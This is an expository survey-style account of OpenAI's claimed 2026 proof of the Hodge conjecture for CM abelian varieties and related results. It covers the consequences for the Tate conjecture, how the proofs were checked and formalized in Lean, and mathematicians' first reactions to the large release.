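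The forms on this surface come from theta series. The classical example is the sum $\sum_n e^{-\pi n^2 t}$ over all integers $n$, which has a symmetry under $t\mapsto 1/t$. OpenAI's manuscript uses theta series attached to $V$. Their Taylor coefficients, corrected by a Gaussian factor, give holomorphic one-forms on $S$. Adding products of pairs of these one-forms gives a holomorphic two-form.

Stephen Kudla and John Millson pioneered the use of theta series to construct cohomology classes on such quotients. Nicolas Bergeron, Millson and Colette Moeglin later used them to prove the Hodge conjecture in many degrees on ball quotients. According to the survey, most of this part of OpenAI's argument extends their work.

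The new idea is a way to ensure that $I$ is not zero. Here $\xi$ is the two-form belonging to $v_1$ and $v_2$, and $\xi'$ is the one belonging to $v_3$ and $v_4$. The integral of $\xi\wedge\bar\xi$ is positive whenever $\xi$ is not zero, because in coordinates it is the integral of a squared absolute value. The integral of $\xi\wedge\bar\xi'$ need not be positive when the two forms are different.

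To handle this, the manuscript splits the data behind a theta series into a discrete part and a continuous part. It fixes the discrete input and the level, and varies only a complex structure at the compact place. The level must stay fixed so that both forms are defined on the same surface. The integral depends continuously on the varying data, so it stays nonzero. Weak approximation, a theorem about approximating real solutions by rational ones, then supplies a rational choice of data with the other sign pattern. The data must be rational for the form to be connected to a CM abelian variety.

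The survey calls this step "fixed-input variation" and reports finding no precedent for it. It also lists the continuity claim among the central points to check. The step overcomes the obstacle that had stopped earlier work. Hazama's reduction had already identified suitable classes but gave no way to show that they come from subvarieties.

### Matching the forms to abelian varieties

The one-forms must also come from the CM abelian varieties required by the reduction. Every projective surface $S$ has an Albanese variety, which is an abelian variety with the same holomorphic one-forms as $S$. Every map from $S$ to an abelian variety factors through it, up to translation. It is therefore enough to show that the Albanese variety has the required CM varieties among its factors.

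OpenAI's proof identifies the factors by reducing modulo a prime $q$. The surface belongs to a moduli space, whose points correspond to abelian varieties with extra structure. This space has algebraic correspondences called Hecke operators, which act on its Albanese variety. Reducing modulo $q$ also gives a Frobenius map, which raises coordinates to a power of $q$. If $q$ splits in a suitable way, this map satisfies a cubic equation whose coefficients involve the Hecke operators.

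On a CM factor, Frobenius acts on each line as multiplication by a number. The power of $q$ dividing this number, called the slope, shows the sign in the CM type. Weak admissibility, a condition from $p$-adic Hodge theory, relates slopes to Hodge types and makes them equal for a one-dimensional piece, so the arithmetic modulo $q$ determines which lines have type $(1,0)$. This gives maps from the surface to the right CM varieties.

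The proof uses established technical results, including the comparison between cohomology modulo $q$ and over the complex numbers. It avoids Jonathan Rogawski's classification of automorphic forms on unitary groups in three variables, which is much more technically demanding. An inconsistent sign in the argument would pair the surface with the wrong abelian varieties, so the survey lists the sign conventions among the points that need checking.

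### Compared with Markman's approach

Markman's method needs sheaves to deform along a family, and nobody has shown that they do above dimension six. OpenAI's argument, as the survey presents it, finds a surface for each relation and doesn't deform any cycles; only the data behind a differential form vary.

The result covers CM varieties of every dimension, with symmetries in any CM field, but not the other members of the families that contain them. Markman's theorems cover whole families, but only in low dimensions.

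The survey classifies the proof as a new combination of established ingredients, with fixed-input variation as its main new device. This assessment is provisional because a literature search can miss earlier work. The manuscript doesn't rely on any other manuscript in its result family, but the others use its theorem.

### Further results about complex varieties

One consequence is Grothendieck's generalised Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. Suppose a rational subspace of $H^k(A,\mathbb{Q})$ splits into types $(p,q)$ with both $p$ and $q$ at least $c$. The generalised conjecture is that all classes in this subspace come from a subvariety of codimension $c$. If $k=2c$, every class in the subspace has type $(c,c)$, and the statement reduces to the ordinary conjecture.

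Hazama and Salman Abdulali had shown that the ordinary conjecture for all CM abelian varieties implies the generalised one for them. Lowering $p$ and $q$ by $c$ turns the subspace into a Hodge structure of degree $k-2c$, which also occurs in the cohomology of some CM abelian variety $B$. The isomorphism between the two copies is a Hodge class on $B\times A$. By OpenAI's theorem, this class comes from a cycle, and its projection to $A$ has codimension at least $c$. The generalised conjecture for $A$ therefore relies on the ordinary one for the larger variety $B\times A$, which the theorem covers because it applies in every dimension.

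The theorem also settles the conjecture for some varieties that are not abelian, including the Fermat hypersurfaces

$$x_0^m + x_1^m + \dots + x_n^m = 0.$$

In 1979, Tetsuji Shioda and Toshiyuki Katsura showed how to build these hypersurfaces from products of Fermat curves $x^m+y^m=z^m$. The Jacobians of Fermat curves are isogenous to products of CM abelian varieties, so the Hodge classes on the hypersurfaces come from classes that the theorem covers.

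### The Tate conjecture over finite fields

The most important consequence is the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields. Let $A$ be an abelian variety over a field with $q$ elements. The Frobenius map acts on the cohomology of $A$ with coefficients in the $\ell$-adic numbers, where $\ell$ is a prime that does not divide $q$. A Tate class is a class of degree $2p$ that Frobenius multiplies by $q^p$. The classes of subvarieties are Tate classes, and the conjecture is that they span the space of all Tate classes.

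A CM hypothesis loses no generality over finite fields. Taira Honda and Tate showed that every abelian variety over a finite field is isogenous to the reduction of a CM abelian variety, possibly after enlarging the field. Reducing a variety means taking its equations modulo a prime. Subvarieties reduce to subvarieties, so if a Hodge class on the CM variety is algebraic, its reduction is also algebraic.

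This does not yet prove the Tate conjecture, because the reduction can have Tate classes that do not come from Hodge classes on the chosen CM variety. One example is the elliptic curve $E$ with $\tau=i$, given by $y^2=x^3-x$. Over the complex numbers, the Hodge classes of degree 2 on $E\times E$ have rank 4. Reducing $E$ modulo a prime $p\equiv 3 \pmod 4$ gives a supersingular curve with additional symmetries that do not lift to $E$. Over the field with $p^2$ elements, the degree 2 cohomology of this curve's self-product has dimension 6 and consists entirely of Tate classes.

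The two extra classes come from divisors on the reduced variety, so they are algebraic. But Tate classes of higher degree might come neither from divisors nor from the reduction of a single CM variety. Milne recalled in *The Tate Conjecture for Certain Abelian Varieties over Finite Fields* (1999) that he had proved the Tate conjecture assuming the Hodge conjecture for all CM abelian varieties. His proof compares symmetry groups acting on cohomology. One group fixes the classes generated by divisors, another fixes the Hodge classes on CM varieties, and Frobenius generates a smaller group that fixes the Tate classes. Milne showed, roughly, that the smaller group is the intersection of the other two, so divisors and reduced Hodge classes together account for all Tate classes.

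Milne's argument uses many CM varieties at once, so proving the Hodge conjecture in a single dimension is not enough. OpenAI's theorem proves the full assumption that the argument needs. Li's September theorem on fivefolds over finite fields became a special case a few weeks later.

One can express the result in terms of counting points. The zeta function of $A$ is a power series that encodes the number of points of $A$ over each finite extension of its field. The Tate conjecture implies that the order of its pole at $q^{-r}$ equals the number of independent classes of subvarieties of codimension $r$. In the supersingular example, over the field with $q=p^2$ elements, the pole at $q^{-1}$ has order 6. *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* had already proved this formula for all powers of abelian varieties of dimension at most four, and it is now known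 for every abelian variety over a finite field.

A further theorem of Milne, from 2002, gives the Hodge standard conjecture for abelian varieties in every characteristic. This conjecture predicts the sign of certain intersection numbers. On a surface, it amounts to the classical fact that a curve cannot have positive self-intersection if its intersection number with an ample divisor is zero. Hodge theory proves the analogous statement in higher dimensions over the complex numbers, but that argument does not work modulo a prime. *Reasoning is topologically simple* pairs OpenAI's manuscript with Milne's 2002 paper.

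### Other fields

Over fields that are not finite, proving the Tate conjecture generally requires more than the Hodge conjecture. Over number fields, the usual additional ingredient is the Mumford–Tate conjecture, which compares the symmetry groups of Hodge classes and Tate classes. If the Hodge and Mumford–Tate conjectures both hold for an abelian variety, so does the Tate conjecture. The Mumford–Tate conjecture is a classical theorem for CM abelian varieties, so OpenAI's theorem implies the Tate conjecture for them over number fields. OpenAI's theorem does not prove the cases of the Hodge conjecture needed to extend this argument to other abelian varieties.

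Function fields in characteristic $p$ are harder because an abelian variety over such a field has no Hodge structure, so one has to lift it to characteristic zero before the Mumford–Tate conjecture makes sense. In November, *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* completed the proof for fourfolds over all finitely generated fields. The key step is to lift each of the hardest fourfolds, up to isogeny, together with all its symmetries. An analogue of the Mumford–Tate conjecture still fails for some fourfolds, which need separate treatment. The paper cites the CM theorem for finite fields but takes its cycles for the function-field case mainly from Markman's results.

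The method will not extend easily to higher dimensions. It uses restrictions on the possible symmetry groups of Tate classes, and Oliver Bültel found abelian sixfolds in characteristic $p$ that violate them.

### What remains open

The Hodge conjecture is still open for most abelian varieties of dimension six and above, even though CM varieties are dense in the standard families. This means that every member of such a family has CM varieties arbitrarily close to it. For sixfolds of Weil type with a discriminant other than $-1$, for example, OpenAI's theorem shows that the Weil classes are algebraic on a dense set of members.

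Density is not enough, though, because there are only countably many CM members, and the closed subsets on which a given class is algebraic might consist of little more than those isolated points. Markman's argument avoided this problem by starting from an open set of members.

If the degrees of the cycles were bounded by a fixed number, the result would extend from the CM members to the whole family. Finitely many closed subsets would then contain all the CM members, and because the CM members are dense, those subsets would together make up the whole family. OpenAI's construction uses a different surface for each relation, and no such bound appears in the survey.

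Another route is through Grothendieck's standard conjecture of Lefschetz type, under which certain natural maps on cohomology come from algebraic cycles. Milne explains in a 2022 paper how this would imply the Hodge conjecture for all abelian varieties. That result goes back to Abdulali and André. The standard conjecture is known for abelian varieties, but the argument also depends on it for the total spaces of families of abelian varieties.

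Little is known about the conjecture beyond abelian varieties and varieties built from them. *On the Hodge conjecture for hyper-Kähler varieties of generalized Kummer type* (October 2026) proves it for one kind of hyperkähler variety in every dimension divisible by four. Previously, mathematicians had proved it in full for only two deformation types of hyperkähler varieties, of dimensions four and six. The new proof uses recent results about abelian fourfolds of Weil type, so it too depends on a link to abelian varieties. A general hypersurface with many Hodge classes usually has no such link and no comparable supply of symmetries.

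The Millennium Prize for the Hodge conjecture remains unclaimed because OpenAI's theorem covers only a special class of varieties and no known argument reduces the general conjecture to that class.

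## How the proof was checked

By the end of November 2026, mathematicians had not finally established that OpenAI's proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties was correct, according to Век's *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article of 28 November. Dongryul Kim, a researcher in London whose work the result affects, told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. *What the Machine Invented* reports that on 11 October there was no version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. A complete one would have settled most of the doubts that remained in November.

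The survey does not verify the proof. Its author, Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to read the manuscripts and OpenAI's GPT-6 to help review the results. Xie lists the Hodge theorem among the results for which human checking would matter most. The manuscript's source file has about 3,900 lines and carries the date of the release, 6 October, so this version can have had little review before publication. A reader can check the proof without first checking any other OpenAI manuscript.

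Other mathematicians have started to cite the theorem, but their citations don't show that they have checked the proof. The main result of *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds*, for example, relies on Markman's cycles rather than OpenAI's theorem, so it would hold even if OpenAI's manuscript contained an error.

Agreement with known theorems is also weak evidence that the proof is correct, because a true statement can be given a flawed proof. OpenAI's theorem is consistent with Markman's results in dimensions up to five and with Li's theorem on fivefolds over finite fields.

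### Signs and continuity

The survey singles out the proof's sign conventions and a claim about continuity as points to check. Small examples show what can go wrong with the signs. Take the elliptic curve $y^2=x^3-x$ modulo 5. It has eight points over the field with five elements, including the point at infinity, so Frobenius acts on the two lines in its cohomology as multiplication by the roots of

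$$T^2+2T+5,$$

which are $-1+2i$ and $-1-2i$. To find the slopes, one has to choose a square root of $-1$ in the 5-adic numbers. If $i$ is the root that leaves remainder 3 on division by 5, then $-1+2i$ is divisible by 5 and $-1-2i$ is not. With the other root, the two numbers trade places. In cohomology, the line with the divisible number has type $(1,0)$, but an author who uses homology or the inverse of Frobenius gets different signs.

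The proof still works if every sign in it is reversed, because $v_1+v_2=v_3+v_4$ stays true when all four functions change sign. Reversing only some of the signs can make the relation false. In the example with three surfaces, $v_P+v_Q$ and $v_R+v_S$ both equal 2 at the identity symmetry. Reversing the sign of $P$ alone changes the left side to 0, and there is no Hodge class.

The continuity claim is that the integral $I$ varies continuously with the data that define the theta series. For the classical series $\sum_n e^{-\pi n^2t}$, continuity is easy to prove. When $t\ge t_0>0$, each term is at most $e^{-\pi n^2t_0}$, so the series converges uniformly and its sum is continuous. The manuscript's forms come from Taylor coefficients of more complicated series, and a reader has to find a comparable bound over the whole surface. Continuity guarantees a nonzero integral only near the starting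 data, so the rational data from weak approximation must lie close enough to the starting data and still have the required sign pattern.

### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, all about other cases of the Hodge conjecture. Another 14 had needed repairs by 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, who consider this normal in frontier mathematical research. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts. The true error rate could be much higher, since few people can have read more than a handful of them in four days. On 11 October the repository listed 719 manuscripts in the same 372 families.

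All three withdrawn manuscripts failed because of the sign error that Lekili and Sheridan described, a misreading of the convention in a 2013 paper.

Such a mistake is hard to find by reading only the manuscript, because it concerns what another paper proves. The CM proof could contain a similar mistake. It doesn't use the withdrawn argument, but like that argument, it combines results from papers with different conventions.

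If the CM proof is correct, it recovers part of the withdrawn result on split abelian eightfolds, namely that every one with complex multiplication has algebraic Weil classes. The question is open again for the others.

### What a Lean certificate guarantees

A complete Lean proof would rule out this kind of mismatch, as long as it included a proof of the cited theorem. Lean would store the sign convention in a single definition, and a step that used the opposite sign would fail. But if the formalizer assumed the theorem with the wrong sign, Lean would accept the rest of the proof.

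noze explains how to look for such assumptions. Mathlib rests on three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists all the axioms that a theorem uses, so an extra one is easy to spot. The word `sorry` marks a gap that Lean accepts provisionally, and everything built on that gap is unproved. A tactic called `native_decide` leaves some calculations to compiled code, so anyone who relies on the result must also trust the compiler.

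On 1 August, OpenAI published an earlier, smaller release with 249 pages of results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, including Lean certificates for all ten with no `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). In October, about 156 of 372 problems (42%) had complete certificates.

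How often results were formalized varied greatly by field. *What the Machine Invented* examined 38 prominent families and labelled the main result of 19 as formalized, though it inspected two of those only in part. The label applied to seven of nine families in combinatorics, related geometry and complexity theory, but to only two of nine in number theory and arithmetic geometry, the group that includes the Hodge proof.

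OpenAI's repository has short challenge files that contain target statements, often with `sorry` in place of a proof, so a person can check what a formal theorem states without going through hundreds of files. Configuration files point to the full proofs. The configurations that Xie inspected turn off an optional second check by nanoda, an independent program that implements Lean's rules.

Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to the survey's AI readings, 17 of the 19 labelled results were faithful. The readings covered only part of one other result and did not assess the statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Xie didn't run Lean on any of the proofs. The Lean files for the proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory use obfuscated names, which makes them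 harder for a person to read.

### Stating the Hodge theorem in Lean

A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture requires definitions of a smooth projective variety, its rational cohomology, the type of a cohomology class, and the class of a subvariety. OpenAI's theorem also requires defining abelian varieties and complex multiplication. In 2025 Mathlib had schemes (which generalise varieties), singular homology, and CM fields, but it lacked the Hodge decomposition and the map from algebraic cycles to cohomology.

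AI models can write missing theory. For instance, the Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture includes new formal proofs of two major earlier theorems that it depends on. But a person has to check every new definition that appears in the final statement.

Abelian varieties allow a shortcut. Write $A=V/\Lambda$, where $V$ is a complex vector space and $\Lambda$ a lattice in it. A rational class of degree $k$ on $A$ is then an alternating function $\omega$ of $k$ lattice vectors that is linear in each of them and has rational values. It extends to all vectors in $V$. A Hodge class is such a function with $k=2p$ and

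$$\omega(cv_1,\dots,cv_{2p}) = |c|^{2p}\,\omega(v_1,\dots,v_{2p}) \quad\text{for every complex number } c.$$

This works because a class of type $(a,b)$ is multiplied by $c^a\bar c^{\,b}$, which equals $|c|^{2p}$ for every $c$ only if $a=b=p$.

Now suppose that the formalizer makes a small mistake and gives $\omega$ only $p$ arguments, but leaves the factor $|c|^{2p}$ unchanged. Setting $c=2$ gives

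$$2^p\,\omega(v_1,\dots,v_p) = 4^p\,\omega(v_1,\dots,v_p),$$

so $\omega=0$ whenever $p\ge1$. The only "Hodge class" is zero, which is the class of the empty combination of subvarieties. The statement that every Hodge class is algebraic is now true, and its proof takes a few lines. Lean would accept it with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, although the theorem tells us nothing about the Hodge conjecture.

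A definition that is too broad usually causes less trouble. Suppose the formalizer requires only that multiplying all the arguments of $\omega$ by $i$ leave it unchanged. This condition gives exactly the right classes in degree 2, but in degree 4 it also admits the real part of $dz_1\,dz_2\,dz_3\,dz_4$ on the product of four copies of the elliptic curve with $\tau=i$, because $i^4=1$. This class is rational but has no part of type $(2,2)$, so it cannot come from subvarieties. The formal theorem would be false, and the formalizer would notice the problem when the proof failed.

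The class of a subvariety $Z$ is harder to define. One can characterize it by integrating differential forms over $Z$, but $Z$ may have singular points, so one must first prove that the integrals converge. Formalizing the proof would take much more work than formalizing the statement, because it also requires formal versions of theta series on ball quotients, Hecke operators and crystalline cohomology (a cohomology theory for varieties modulo a prime).

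### The quasi-Riemann proof

OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis has had much more checking. It shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above $7/8$. The nontrivial zeros all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and they are symmetric about its centre line, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Previously, mathematicians could rule them out only in a thin region that narrows towards the edge. Leech and colleagues explain that the number of primes up to $x$ is now known to differ from the predicted value by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The theorem also covers Dirichlet $L$-functions, which are used to study primes in arithmetic progressions.

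The main manuscript is 199 pages long and dated 5 October. A human-edited companion from 30 September proves the weaker bound $11/12$.

The argument uses the Möbius function $\mu(n)$. This is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides $n$. Otherwise it is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on whether $n$ has an even or odd number of prime factors. For real part above 1,

$$\frac{1}{\zeta(s)} = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\mu(n)}{n^s}.$$

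If the sum of $\mu(n)$ up to $x$ grows no faster than about $x^{7/8}$, this series converges for all $s$ with real part above $7/8$. Then $1/\zeta(s)$ is finite in that region, so $\zeta(s)$ has no zeros there.

The manuscript bounds such a sum by embedding it in a large family of sums, one for each $u$ in the integers of $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-3})$. It forms them by multiplying each term of the original sum by a sextic residue symbol $\chi_n(u)$, which is zero or a sixth root of unity. When $u$ is the sixth power of a prime $p$, the symbol equals 1 unless $p$ divides $n$, so each such $u$ gives nearly the original sum again. If the squares of the sums in the family are small enough on average, the original sum must be small too.

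At most about $U^{1/6}$ of the values of $u$ up to size $U$ are sixth powers of primes, so the average has to be very small. *What the Machine Invented* compares the required bound to the generalised Riemann hypothesis on average.

To get this bound, the manuscript first applies Poisson summation, which turns the symbols into Gauss sums. An identity then absorbs the Möbius function and leaves cubic Gauss sums, which are the coefficients of a theta function that Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson studied. The symmetry of that function turns the sextic symbols into quadratic ones, for which a stronger estimate was already known.

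The main result has a Lean proof. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for manipulation. They also link to an independent replication of the check.

Even a statement this short must be read carefully. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so $1/8$ becomes 0. If a formalizer wrote the bound as $1-1/8$ and accidentally computed it in whole numbers, the theorem would exclude only zeros with real part above 1. Riemann noted in 1859 that no such zeros exist, and Mathlib already contains a proof.

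Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had also unpacked the argument, unlike other recent AI proofs. They included Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose earlier techniques the proof uses. Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result, which gave number theorists a strong reason to read the proof.

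This proof was easier to check than the Hodge proof in several ways. It had a formal version, a short statement built on an existing definition, and a companion edited by people, and specialists already knew its main techniques. The Hodge proof had no formal version or human editing, and it combines the theory of ball quotients with $p$-adic Hodge theory and algebraic cycles. Few mathematicians know all of these subjects well.

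In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians were still assessing this separate result on 28 November, according to Век, but some members of the Lean community were already fully confident in it.

Mathematicians extended the quasi-Riemann result within a week of its release. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, worked with Dean Cureton on the zeta functions of all number fields. The Dedekind zeta function of a number field $K$ is a sum over the nonzero ideals of its ring of integers,

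$$\zeta_K(s)=\sum_{\mathfrak a}\frac{1}{N(\mathfrak a)^s},$$

where $N(\mathfrak a)$ is the size of the ideal. For $K=\mathbb{Q}$ this is the Riemann zeta function. The paper proves that $\zeta_K$ has no zeros with real part above $1-1/6000$, whatever the field. The excluded strip is 750 times narrower than in OpenAI's theorem.

For some fields, OpenAI's theorem already gives more. The zeta function of $\mathbb{Q}(i)$, for instance, is the Riemann zeta function times a Dirichlet $L$-function, so the $7/8$ bound applies. But the zeta functions of most number fields, such as the field generated by a root of $x^5-x-1$, don't factor this way.

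In the abstract, Thorner credits the strategy to recent work on Artin's primitive root conjecture, which gave a narrower zero-free region for certain fields. AxiomProver, an AI system from the company Axiom Math, generated the new proofs and checked them in Lean. The hardest part was formalizing work by David Kazhdan and Patterson on metaplectic forms, a class of functions that includes the cubic theta function in OpenAI's argument. Hexagon, the website that hosts the paper, labels each paper by how much of it people understand, and this one is labeled "some parts".

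## The first reactions, October 2026

The best-known comments from mathematicians in October were about the whole release or results other than the Hodge proof. Most commentators thought the results were important. They disagreed about whether OpenAI should have produced them, and many objected to how the company published them.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), posted on a mathematicians' blog on 8 October, collects many of the early opinions. The hosts asked for gut feelings, and contributors gave their names but not their universities or career stages. Hagen's *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026) later asked mathematicians to answer 6 or 14 questions publicly and in their own words, to find out how opinions depend on such circumstances. Neither project is a representative survey. The first reactions also came too early to be evidence that the proofs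 are correct. Henry Wilton, for example, cared about at least 13 of the problems but had not yet looked at any of the solutions in detail. The reactions do show how much the problems mattered to specialists.

### Which results impressed specialists

The New York Times report of 8 October, reprinted in The Straits Times, opens with Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University saying that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The opening does not name the proof, but he almost certainly meant the quasi-Riemann proof and not the one on the Hodge conjecture, because he is a number theorist and the summary printed with the article mentions only the quasi-Riemann result.

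Other number theorists were just as surprised by the quasi-Riemann proof. Tim Santens had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had expected without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis.

Xiaolei Wu woke up on the last day of a national holiday in China to many messages containing the same file, and found that OpenAI claimed to have solved almost all the major open problems in group theory. One result is that Thompson's group $F$ is not amenable, which means there is no way to average over the group that multiplication leaves unchanged. Another disproves the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture, about the dimensions of spaces associated with groups. Wu found that less surprising, perhaps because Mladen Bestvina and Noel Brady had shown in 1997 that this conjecture and the Whitehead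 conjecture, which is still open, cannot both be true.

Wu was also amazed by the proof of the Boone–Higman conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. A group has a solvable word problem if an algorithm can decide whether any given product of its generators equals the identity. The conjecture is that a finitely generated group has this property exactly when it sits inside a simple group with finitely many generators and relations. (A simple group has no quotients except itself and the trivial group.)

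One direction is easy. To test whether a product $w$ in such a simple group equals the identity, one can run two searches at the same time. The first lists all consequences of the group's relations and eventually finds $w$ if it equals the identity. The second adds $w=1$ as a new relation. If $w$ is not the identity, this makes the group trivial, because the group is simple, and the second search eventually detects it. The hard direction is to construct a suitable simple group around every group with a solvable word problem. Wu noted that the simple group in OpenAI's solution can even satisfy a strong finiteness condition called type $F_\infty$.

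In theoretical computer science, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture drew the most personal response. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) called the day of the release one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. Häggström (2026) went further in the title of a post, *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, and pointed to five manuscripts on percolation, the study of random networks. Häggström had tried to solve some of these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s. The post exaggerated by describing each of the 722 manuscripts as the solution of a famous problem. OpenAI described only 63% of its 372 problems as fully solved.

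### Reasons to welcome the release

The strongest reason was that the release gives mathematicians new methods as well as answers. For example, Roman Sauer often replaces a manifold, a space that looks like ordinary space near each point, with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. He had used this trick in a paper with Sabine Braun about curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve problems 207 and 335, which he considered as far apart as two problems could be. Sauer was stunned and concluded that mathematicians should broaden their idea of what they do instead of retreating to whatever AI cannot yet do.

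People can learn such methods only if they can see the proofs. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s mathematical breakthroughs roil the field* that experts had expected AI to revolutionize mathematics only if it supplied proofs along with its answers. OpenAI did this by making the manuscripts free to download. The company had announced more than 100 solutions on 21 September without details, so for the 15 days until publication, mathematicians could not know whether OpenAI had already solved the problem they were working on.

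Aaronson did not expect direct practical uses. One manuscript gives a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The usual method needs about $n\log n$ steps for $n$ data points, and nobody had improved on this since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new number of steps as roughly

$$n\,(\log n)^{0.9999999999999},$$

without vouching for the exact number of nines. For $n=2^{40}$, about a trillion data points, the old formula gives 44 trillion steps if one ignores constant factors and takes logarithms to base 2. The new formula saves about 16 of them. The importance of the result is that $n\log n$ is not the limit. Aaronson expected practical value to come later, once people had understood the ideas behind the results and applied them elsewhere.

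Some of the results also contradicted what experts had expected. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer can efficiently perform any operation on $n$ quantum bits if it can consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. Most specialists thought it could not, but OpenAI's manuscript proves that it can. The proof does not provide an efficient way to construct the table.

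### Too many papers at once

The Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship. Terence Tao posted the statement as a guest contribution on a widely read blog. Wilton compared the release to a tsunami and expected it to take months to check and digest even the proofs on the problems Wilton cared about. Bryna Kra gave a similar warning about the whole collection in The Korea Daily's *AI Math Challenges* (2026). Kra said that open problems guide mathematicians' research like lighthouses, and that the methods people find on the way are achievements too. Publishing hundreds of solutions at once removes many of these guides before anyone has absorbed the methods.

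A project called First Proof gives a rough idea of how much work checking takes. Its organisers gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers, according to *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026). They had at most 40 solutions to grade, and a human solution to every problem for comparison. At the same ratio, it would take about 540 mathematicians to grade OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, most of which have no human solution to compare with.

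The volume of new papers was already a concern before the release. On 1 October arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post their preprints, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its moderators only screen papers, while journal referees have to read them much more closely, so each difficult manuscript is a larger burden for referees. Under the new limit, a single submitter would need about 30 years to post all of OpenAI's manuscripts. OpenAI avoided adding to arXiv's queue by using GitHub, but this went against the advisory group's request for a repository that no AI company controls. Meeting that request through arXiv would have been hard with a release of this size.

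The best reply to the complaint about volume is AGMAI's own first principle. The advisory group had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, but its first principle was that they should release any significant results they did produce "as soon as possible". If OpenAI had held back most of the 372 results to make the release easier to digest, mathematicians would have kept working on problems it had already solved. OpenAI could instead have published a list of the solved problems immediately and the manuscripts in stages, which would have eased the pressure on readers but left them waiting for proofs that already existed.

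### Hard to read and unevenly checked

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years. On the night of the release, she sent Aaronson a series of text messages about the proof. The manuscript used earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results, and its citations were often irrelevant. She found the paper impossible to read without AI. For instance, the proof depends on a test that must usually accept correct encodings and usually reject bad ones. To find out how well the test does both, she asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

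Moshkovitz still thought there was a lot to learn from the proof, which is based on a strange new code unlike those specialists had been using. The manuscript also has a Lean certificate, so its correctness does not depend on how well people can read it. The Hodge manuscript has no such certificate, so if its proof is also hard to follow, readers cannot easily tell an unexplained step from a wrong one.

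Kra's main concern was that readers who get stuck have "no one to ask". The Korea Daily reports that Tao felt the same frustration, but does not link his comment to a particular result. Moshkovitz's experience suggests that readers can ask an AI model some of their questions. But the model that found the proofs was not public, so they had to use a different one, which could reconstruct an argument but might not be able to explain why the first model had used it.

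Kra also said that a student planning such an announcement would have been told to take more time and be more careful, and pointed to the withdrawn manuscripts. Leech and colleagues countered that repairs are normal in research at this level. They are, but authors normally find many of their mistakes by explaining a proof to colleagues before they publish it. Nobody outside OpenAI had set the release date, and the company released the collection a week after receiving AGMAI's written advice, which left little time to rewrite hundreds of papers.

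### Secrecy and missing authors

Wilton's criticism was broader. Wilton thought that by naming no authors, OpenAI implied that mathematics is no longer a human activity. Wilton also objected that the company had not submitted the papers to journals, explained how it chose the problems, or said how often its model failed.

The last of these complaints was partly mistaken, because OpenAI had published the number of problems it posed, though not how it chose them.

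The complaint about authors is hard to resolve because, by the custom that AGMAI described, authors understand their paper and take responsibility for it. If OpenAI had put its employees' names on hundreds of proofs they did not understand, it would have broken this custom more seriously than by naming nobody. Journals would have had the same problem, since referees expect authors to answer their questions. Submitting all the manuscripts would also have given referees more work. OpenAI could have avoided these problems by submitting only the results that one of its mathematicians could explain and defend.

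### Should OpenAI have done this at all?

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the work itself. It wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work", denied that the release advances the subject, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of showing total disregard for scientific norms by ignoring AGMAI's opening request.

Aaronson replied on 9 October by imagining the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted all those strange new identities. Aaronson gave three reasons why mathematicians could not expect companies to leave their problems alone. First, the Association had offered no argument that such restraint would benefit the public and not just mathematicians' careers. Second, mathematical problems are open to anyone, including a company that people hate. Third, nobody could enforce a ban once similar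 models were available to every subscriber. He added that the Association speaks only for its members, but agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

These are good arguments against the claim that a result needs an invitation, but they don't address the Association's concern about human understanding. Hardy invited Ramanujan to Cambridge and worked with him for years, whereas readers of OpenAI's proofs could not collaborate like that with the model that wrote them.

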